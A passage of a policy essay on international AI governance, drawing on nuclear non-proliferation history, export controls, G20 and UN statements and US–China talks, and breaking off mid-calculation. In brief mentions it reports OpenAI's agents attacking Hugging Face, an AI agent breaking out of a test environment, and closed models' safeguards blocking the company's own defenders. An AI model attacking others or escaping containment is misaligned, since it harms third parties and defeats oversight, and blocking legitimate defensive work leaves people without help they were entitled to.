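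Less than a week later, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down and citing public statements by the companies' leaders (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Those statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since each executive could have come to favour the same policy independently. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their safety teams away from competitors.

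Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, and Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Both could be right. Most of what the companies need to do first, such as warning each other about a contractor's open internet connection, is probably lawful already, but Altman's view is less convincing for an agreed limit on the pace of development.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about cooperation between competing AI companies. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An exemption could protect a cartel disguised as a safety agreement, and Congress might find it hard to repeal. Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission should state that they will judge good-faith safety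 research under the rule of reason. In 2014 the two agencies similarly said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2024 they withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors, so companies now have less guidance to rely on.

Guidance helps companies predict when the government is likely to sue, but it doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs and would not have prevented the September lawsuit. That risk is probably tolerable for sharing incidents and testing together. For a limit on pace, a law that sets the same limit for every developer would be safer than guidance or a waiver, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other. It would also bind the developer that refused to join. Amodei's November proposals move toward such a law, though Leicht judged in September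 that Congress was unlikely to act in time and that President Trump wasn't interested.

An American waiver would also apply only in the United States. The EU has its own ban on anticompetitive agreements, which can apply to companies based elsewhere if their agreement affects European customers. If American developers agreed on a pace with the US government's approval, the European Commission could still fine them.

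## Giving other countries a reason to accept limits

Even if American developers and their government agreed on a pace for AI development, they would need help from countries outside the agreement. Chips pass through those countries' ports, data centres stand on their land, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. A government that will never train a frontier model may reasonably ask what it would get for enforcing limits on those that do. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear energy after 1945. Its first plan failed, but a later one attracted nearly every country by offering nuclear technology in return for inspection.

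### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could lead to a bomb. The committee thought inspectors could never keep up with national plants whose owners wanted to cheat. If the authority alone were allowed to own such plants, finding one owned by anyone else would prove a violation.

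Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

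*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons in this history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and warn that rivals won't accept an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. That is probably right, but Stalin already had a bomb programme and might have refused any plan. Other authors in the review also blame excessive secrecy and American domestic politics for the plan's failure.

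### Technology in return for inspection

By 1953 Britain also had the bomb, and a monopoly was no longer possible. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech that December, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote nuclear technology and check that nobody used its help for weapons. It hardly ever acted as the fuel bank Eisenhower had described, because the suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly.

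The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, turned this offer into a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy and committed all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being, but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

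The inspections, known as safeguards, are mainly a form of accounting. A plant's operator reports its stocks and shipments of uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the figures with measurements, seals and cameras. For any period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result is rarely zero, since material sticks to pipes and instruments are imperfect. The IAEA compares it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The method works well at an ordinary power station, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. A large reprocessing plant might extract 8 tonnes of plutonium from used fuel each year. A measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors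 there also have to watch the process.

Inspectors can't find undeclared material by checking a country's accounts. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA then began to test dust for traces of undeclared work and to use satellite images and tips from foreign intelligence services. Since 1997 it has also offered an Additional Protocol, under which a country declares much more, including its uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and admits inspectors at short notice. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but joining it is voluntary.

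### Reactor companies and the suppliers' group

Private companies built much of what Atoms for Peace promised. After Congress changed the law in 1954, General Electric and Westinghouse could sell reactors to countries that had signed an agreement with the US government on peaceful use. Their customers usually needed American enriched uranium, so the government could threaten to cut off the fuel if a customer broke the agreement.

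This arrangement weakened when other sellers appeared. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, which American vendors could not offer. France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea, though it later abandoned both deals under American pressure. A vendor that insisted on strict conditions could lose the order to one that didn't, much as a careful AI developer can lose customers to a less careful one that moves faster.

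India's nuclear test in May 1974 had already shown the danger. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The main supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year and agreed on common conditions for exports. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group generally required customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear material as a condition of major sales.

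In 2011, the leading reactor-exporting companies published a voluntary code covering safety, security and non-proliferation, after about three years of talks organised by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Governments had agreed on their conditions more than thirty years earlier, so the code mainly supplemented existing rules.

### What the nuclear bargain achieved

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. North Korea is the only country to have joined as a non-nuclear state and then built a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. South Africa dismantled its six weapons before joining in 1991.

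The treaty is only one reason more countries don't have nuclear weapons. American military protection made a bomb less necessary for countries such as Japan and West Germany, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. But the treaty gave governments that preferred to do without nuclear weapons some assurance that their neighbours would do the same, and inspections made secret programmes riskier.

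Sharing the technology also helped some countries move towards a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear agreements from the second half of the twentieth century and found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Nicholas Miller, another political scientist, later found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He thinks such programmes make weapons work easier to detect and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions. The two findings are partly compatible, because research reactors and training can help a weapons programme more than an inspected power station does.

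Unreliable American supply also created a security risk, because it encouraged allies to build an industry that American controls could not protect from theft. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the enrichment company Urenco in the early 1970s, partly to depend less on American fuel. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and used them to help the country build a nuclear bomb.

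The nuclear powers kept some of their promises poorly. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War warheads, but all five recognised nuclear states still have arsenals, and the last treaty limiting the two largest expired in February 2026. Developing countries complain that the suppliers' group restricts technology they were promised under the NPT. In 2008 the group exempted India from its inspection condition, largely at American urging. India gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its weapons, which made other countries' decision to forgo nuclear weapons look less worthwhile.

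### What the Netherlands lost in June 2026

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June because of a US government export-control order, and all customers, including those in Europe, lost access. In answers to parliamentary questions, Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, said the Dutch government had received no warning. The government agreed that users had lost access because of an American decision that Europe had no say in and no right to appeal.

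The immediate damage was small. The models were available again by the time Aerdts replied at the end of August, and she judged that an export ban on any one model would do little direct harm to Dutch competitiveness because good alternatives remained. Companies could also often find software flaws without a frontier model. But no European model was as good as Fable or Mythos, and over time companies without access to such models might become less able to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The order also affected only one developer. A similar order that also covered OpenAI and Google would remove most of the good alternatives.

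Preparing for the next interruption also has drawbacks. Under a Dutch law in force since 15 August, essential organisations must have plans to keep their services running, and those that depend on frontier models must consider the possibility of losing access to them. Aerdts leaves it to each organisation to decide what that requires. She also advises limiting the use of non-European models for routine searches for software flaws, because it would create dependence. A company that follows this advice gives up some protection now to avoid a possible interruption later.

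The Dutch government wants Europe to build more of its own AI but is reluctant to pay for much of it. It has shown tentative interest in a French and German plan for a public-private developer of frontier AI. It still thinks the market should fully finance the very large computing centres known as AI gigafactories, although members of parliament asked it to reconsider after the June order. Europe had only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to a June 2025 estimate cited in their questions, so catching up would be expensive.

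If the United States offers other countries access in return for accepting limits, the lack of warning may matter more to them than the 19 days without Fable. A government considering the offer will want to know what would make the United States withdraw access. Judging by what happened in June, even an ally that has done nothing wrong can lose access without notice if the US government cites national security.

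### Access to models and chips

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France three days after the order. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that delegates discussed letting a few "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models despite the ban on foreigners. No European bank had yet received Mythos, although security experts thought it could greatly strengthen attacks on banks. The EU wanted access to study the model.

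G7 leaders promised in a joint statement to cooperate more closely on AI's risks and opportunities, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). At a private lunch, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) reports Canadian support but no binding result. The American programme that gives trusted partners early access to new models may be unrelated to the G7 idea. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that outsiders did not understand how the programme worked.

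The American offer of computing power is more definite. On 23 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce promised licences for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. If the chips are at least as fast as Nvidia's H100, QAI could use its share to carry out three training runs of 10^26 operations at once, each taking 90 days.

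In return, Qatar accepts rules on physical security, remote access and the identity of customers, and BIS will monitor compliance. Similarly, under the early Atoms for Peace agreements, American inspectors checked American-supplied reactors until the IAEA took over in the 1960s. This arrangement can protect the supplier, but other countries learn little from it. The announced conditions mainly keep unauthorized users from getting or using the chips, and the department mentions no limit on how powerful a model QAI may train.

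The United States also offers a place in Pax Silica, an alliance it launched in December 2025 for countries important to the supply of chips and AI. The Netherlands joined in the summer of 2026, within weeks of losing access to Anthropic's models. The Government of the Netherlands (2026) hopes to make supplies more secure, from raw materials to finished products, and to attract finance and create high-tech jobs. The Netherlands also has bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

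Few countries have a company like ASML. Gomes cites a count of 49 cloud regions with AI chips in China and the United States combined, and 52 in all other countries. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, which has made renting access much cheaper. But a country that rents still depends on the provider and gains little ability to train a model for its own languages and institutions.

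### China's open models and Britain's testing help

Chinese developers already give away models that other countries can keep without accepting inspections. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

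This gap limits what the United States can demand in exchange for access to its best models. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks 30% to 50% as long as the leading model can. If it doubles every two months, this falls to between 9% and 25%. The institute measured hacking skill instead of task length, so the calculation is only a rough guide. It suggests that faster progress would make access to American models more valuable to other countries, while a narrower gap would make it easier for them to refuse the conditions.

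In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang also called for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to share AI more widely, especially with developing countries, and said much less about inspection. The proposal may appeal to governments that resent American export controls, but it does not yet give them a reason to accept limits, because they can download the models without joining anything.

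Britain can offer other countries its experience in testing. Ten have set up institutes like its AISI, often with British help, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Interest grew after AISI evaluated Mythos in April, and Britain said it would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Under the *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the two governments will share information about frontier models and good testing methods, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. A smaller country could learn from this how to judge a model it buys, and the Dutch government has been studying whether to set up its own institute.

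Britain benefits too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts more than 12,500 people in the AI assurance industry that has grown around AISI, and argues that early access to models helps both national security and growth. But that access depends on the United States. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before Britain tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them.

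The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration had withdrawn the request by 11 October. There is a reasonable case for an American security check before an unreleased model goes abroad. But if the check can interrupt British testing at any time, countries relying on Britain's results would need either an agreed time limit for it or testers with independent access.

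### Shared revenue and what the offers ask for

Companies could also share their profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. In their example, the company would give 1% of its annual profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and a larger share above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so payments would start at a profit of $120 billion. A company earning $200 billion would give

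1% × ($200 billion − $120 billion) = $0.8 billion.

That is about 13 cents for each of the six billion people in developing countries. The clause would therefore do little for other countries unless AI profits became far larger, as its designers envisioned. A government that wants hospitals to use AI next year would get more from cheap access and training.

European countries might offer more of that kind of help. Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes (2026), in *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World*, suggest partnerships with countries such as Indonesia, South Africa, India and Brazil. Europe would contribute training, auditing skills, help with data centres, and tools for farming and health care that the partners could adapt. This suits Europe's strengths, but the EU's main programme for investing in digital infrastructure abroad had not yet included AI in its offers.

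The table compares the main offers on their published terms.

| Offer | What a country gets | What it accepts | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chip deals | Licences for advanced chips | Security rules and American monitoring | Refusal of later licences |
| G7 "trusted partners" | Use of restricted American models | Terms not public | A decision by the US government |
| Pax Silica | Trade, finance and more secure supplies | Cooperation on economic security | A change in members' trade policies |
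| Chinese open-weight models | Models it can keep and alter | Usually only a software licence | Developers could stop publishing new ones |
| British testing help | Methods, findings and perhaps joint tests | Sharing its own findings | Loss of Britain's access to American models |

Unlike the NPT, which requires its members to give up nuclear weapons, none of these offers clearly requires a country to limit the AI it develops. The proposal that comes closest is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes as explicitly modelled on Eisenhower's programme. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together limit the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out. Critics fear that such clubs would divide the world into countries with and without advanced AI, as they say the nuclear system did with nuclear weapons.

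### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A nuclear supplier can separate electricity from weapons much more easily than an AI supplier can separate useful work from dangerous work. Ordinary reactor fuel can't explode like a bomb, so the supplier can sell the reactor and withhold the equipment for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. But a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. Filters can help block dangerous requests only while the developer runs the model itself.

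The amount of material needed for a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades. An AI treaty's limits on computing power, however, would have to keep falling, and a country that accepted the original terms might find that the new ones covered its universities.

Most countries also have less to give up than they did in the 1960s, when many governments without nuclear weapons could have built them within a decade or two and their promises not to had real value. Few countries can train a frontier model today, and the restraint that matters most would have to come from the United States and China. Other countries could still register large data centres, stop smuggled chips and refuse to host developers that were avoiding tests. These promises would become more valuable as training a given model became cheaper, which is a reason to seek them before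 more countries have to give something up to make them.

By the mid-1970s the main nuclear suppliers also shared an interest in preventing more countries from getting the bomb, and buyers had few alternatives. AI suppliers have no comparable agreement, and anyone can download a Chinese model without accepting conditions. Hatz also says that people still disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

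The nuclear system has a late addition for the problem the Dutch faced in June, a fuel bank in Kazakhstan that the IAEA finished stocking in 2019 with enough low-enriched uranium for one large reactor. A country that has kept its safeguards agreement can buy from it if political events cut off its normal supply. A similar guarantee for AI might let an approved ally run a copy of a model in a secure data centre on its own territory. The supplier could withdraw the model only with notice and written reasons, except in an emergency. Hosting copies abroad would increase the risk that spies steal the model, so the arrangement would suit only a few well-protected sites. Many more countries could at least get a contract that promises notice and a right of appeal.

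## Reaching agreement between the United States, China and other states

A contract can protect an ally from suddenly losing access to a model, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds. The most important limits would have to cover both the United States and China. Since 2023 governments have looked for common rules through AI summits, the United Nations, the G20 group of large economies, and direct talks between Washington and Beijing. By early December 2026 they had signed many statements and promised one emergency channel, but they had not agreed on any binding limit on frontier AI that covers both countries.

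### Summits and the United Nations

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that a smaller group without China then agreed with the leading companies on testing new models before release. In Seoul six months later, 27 countries and the EU promised to jointly define when a model's risks would become too severe. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* noted that their statement lacked specifics, and the next summit produced no shared thresholds.

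That summit met in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on open and inclusive AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesman told Tech Monitor that the refusal was about Britain's national interest, not about the United States. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, focused on wider access to AI.

According to the UK government, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen asked at Bletchley for an independent scientific community, widely accepted tests and an investigation of every significant incident. Leaders were still asking for much the same in the autumn of 2026.

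The United Nations effort began later and is open to all member states. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI, with the United States voting against. The panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy. In July governments met in Geneva for a Global Dialogue, which the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI. The Dialogue doesn't negotiate rules either, so its main value so far is that countries without an AI industry can hear the evidence and respond to it.

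### What the G20 ministers signed

The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026. Before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada had signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The ministers reached consensus the next day.

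In the six-part statement that the G20 (2026) adopted, ministers want policies that promote innovation, more use of AI in public services, training for workers, and supply chains that depend less on single sources. They leave copyright questions to each country's own legal process, and they want technical standards that don't needlessly obstruct trade. They expect that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs" through competition. They call on members to develop their own governance policies and preserve national sovereignty, while allowing for international discussions.

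The ministers attached a longer list of advice, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). It recommends that governments apply each sector's existing rules first and write new ones only for matters that existing law can't adequately address. It also recommends that they let companies try out new technology under supervision, with exemptions from some rules. When governments consider a regulation, it advises them to count what people lose if they adopt a technology late or never. Neither document mentions frontier models, biological weapons, loss of control or incident reporting.

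Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the result of the G20 innovation ministerial "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) describes it as support for existing regulators over new ones, and for rules about demonstrated harms over hypothetical ones. The point about harms is closer to what Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the meeting than to what the ministers signed. The ministers did not promise to avoid creating new bodies, and the principles leave room for new rules on problems that existing law doesn't cover, which surely include an AI agent breaking out of its developer's test environment.

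A government that wanted mandatory testing could therefore sign the statement without changing its plans. Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU all belong to the G20. Less than three weeks later, the four countries' leaders or ministers and the European Commission signed a very different text.

### The call for mandatory testing

That text began with Norway and Finland at the head of the list, and by 22 September it had the support of 21 countries and the Commission. The full version, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

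1. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on what exists and explore a new international institution. It could set standards, help with verification, and call states together when AI passes agreed levels of capability.

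The first request asks companies for "mandatory" testing but doesn't say who would require it, and no signatory promises a law. The third commits governments only to explore. The missing signatories matter more. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. None of the signatories is home to a developer of the strongest models, so the controls they request would mostly apply to companies based elsewhere.

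States other than the United States and China still have some power over AI developers. The EU can already require tests and fine developers that sell there, and other signatories could copy its rules. A company might ignore a new testing law in Iceland, but would find it much harder to ignore identical laws in Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

### Company heads at the Security Council

On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from three company heads and a scientist. The Council can adopt decisions that bind all UN members, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. The day before the meeting, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

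Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common ways of measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said they would also need ways to verify each other's commitments, common tests, and a system for reporting incidents that affect global security.

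Clem Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, disagreed with part of this. He wanted companies to share the full records of what their agents do, and he said the greatest danger was powerful AI in the hands of a few companies and countries. During the attack, his staff had tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls this an awkward pitch for OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell closed models.

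All four speakers asked for better incident reporting. Their agreement is somewhat significant because OpenAI and Anthropic would have a lot of embarrassing material to report.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

On 9 November President Macron gathered about 50 people in Paris and online, including heads of government and leaders of AI laboratories, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as signatories of the resulting Paris Call. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not on that day's list.

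The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and say they will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format to allow comparison. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and to have ways to shut their systems down. The promise on standards can be no stricter than the standards themselves, and the US government has set few. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the call lacks teeth.

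Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and after the Paris meeting it wanted to bring international AI standards to the group, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets them out:

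1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Governments could turn the second and third guardrails into law fairly quickly, as the EU and California have partly done. The first is still a research problem, since nobody can yet guarantee that the most capable systems will do what people want. The fourth is too vague for an inspector to check. Burnham warned that AI was close to being able to improve itself without human direction, but none of the guardrails limits how fast that may happen.

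| Text | Testing | Incident reports | New international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 ministers' statement, 2 September | No rule on frontier models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; members keep control of their own policies |
| Call by 21 countries, 21 September | Mandatory before release, with independent evaluators | Governments share serious cases | UN members explore one |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Common framework and outside evaluation | Named as an urgent priority | Builds on existing networks |
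| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November | Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Developers report quickly | None proposed so far |

The G20 works by consensus and can't compel anyone, so the United States or China could block a strong compact. Burnham's best chance of agreement may be on technical standards. He promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. In Chapel Hill, the ministers encouraged members to advance the science of measuring AI, and a test standard does this without a new institution. Burnham is also offering AISI's help to other countries, and the latest British budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

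Neither the summit nor the standards can be judged yet. The leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Волков, 2026, *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026. Обновляется*), and AISI has until then to keep Burnham's promise. Expectations for the summit are modest. In the summer, sources told Patrick (2026) that Washington had stripped the agenda of substance and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*).

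### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made more progress toward agreement than their public positions suggest. In September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although officials from both had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden.

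On 24 September, a few hours before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Standing beside Trump later that day, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, but did not say that he shared Trump's wish to leave the technology alone.

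The White House published the results late the next night. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the United States and China will hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and will set up a channel for incidents. They did not specify which incidents count or what each side must tell the other.

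A hotline between governments also depends on what companies tell their own governments, and how quickly. In July, American officials could not have warned Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face until OpenAI's staff had worked out that the company's agents were behind it.

Both sides must also be willing to take each other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that has just lost control of an AI system may also be unwilling to talk.

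Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and the two governments' accounts again differed. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control. Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

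In November 2024, by contrast, both governments recorded in writing that Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding Bessent described covers far more, but China could later deny it. It may still be real, since diplomats sometimes leave an understanding unwritten to give leaders flexibility, but an American general would be unwise to rely on it.

### What each side wants

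The US government objects to new global bodies because it believes they would make the United States lose its lead in AI. Most member states would have no frontier developer, so slow or expensive rules would mainly burden American companies. Such a body might also move too slowly to keep up with the technology, and a rival could join it and cheat.

These worries are reasonable for a body that could block releases, but much weaker for one that collects incident reports or compares test methods, since neither activity would delay a release. The administration also benefits from the kind of institution it distrusts. Stan points out that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, had just warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

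Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, make a more careful case against a single global authority. They argue that AI changes too quickly, and raises too many different problems, for one organisation to handle. They prefer many overlapping groups of governments, companies and researchers, like the loose set of bodies that keeps the internet running. If one fails, others can carry on, and governments can see which methods work. But as they acknowledge, the internet also shows the weakness of this approach, because its engineers had to add much of its security afterwards. Overlapping groups also can't oblige a developer to join, which is the main difficulty in a race.

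China says it supports global rules and human control of AI. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Critics see self-interest in China's position. Roytburg writes that talk of human control lets China present itself as the responsible power, and notes that looser American chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. TechRepublic argues that China joined the G20 consensus for tactical reasons, because China and the United States both benefit from light rules while they compete over open-weight models.

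A country in second place in AI would probably favour rules that slow the leader, whatever it thought about safety. China's fear of losing control of AI could still be sincere, since an escaped AI agent could damage Chinese networks as easily as American ones. Letting outsiders inspect Chinese developers would be a good test of Beijing's sincerity, because a commitment to "human control" doesn't constrain China until someone defines the term and checks compliance.

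Middle powers want a say in AI governance because other countries' decisions repeatedly affect them. Four days after the American order that cut off access to Anthropic's models, Klos and Dassen (2026) proposed in *Motie van dem leden Klos en Dassen* that the Dutch parliament declare that access to AI must not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. They also wanted the government to help Europe develop its own leading models. Having its own frontier developers would give Europe more influence over the rules, but it would also add competitors to the race the rules are meant to slow.

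### Starting with narrow deals

Amodei's advice to begin with small agreements has some precedent. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline and, weeks later, signed a ban on most nuclear tests. They signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and accepted limits on their own missiles in 1972.

A small agreement can help by showing whether the other side keeps its word. Suppose American officials think it equally likely that China will use the incident channel honestly or only for show. An honest government would report 90% of the incidents that American intelligence also learns about independently, and a dishonest one would report 30%. Each report is then three times as likely to come from an honest government. After three reports in a row, the odds that China is honest rise from 1:1 to

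3 × 3 × 3 = 27:1,

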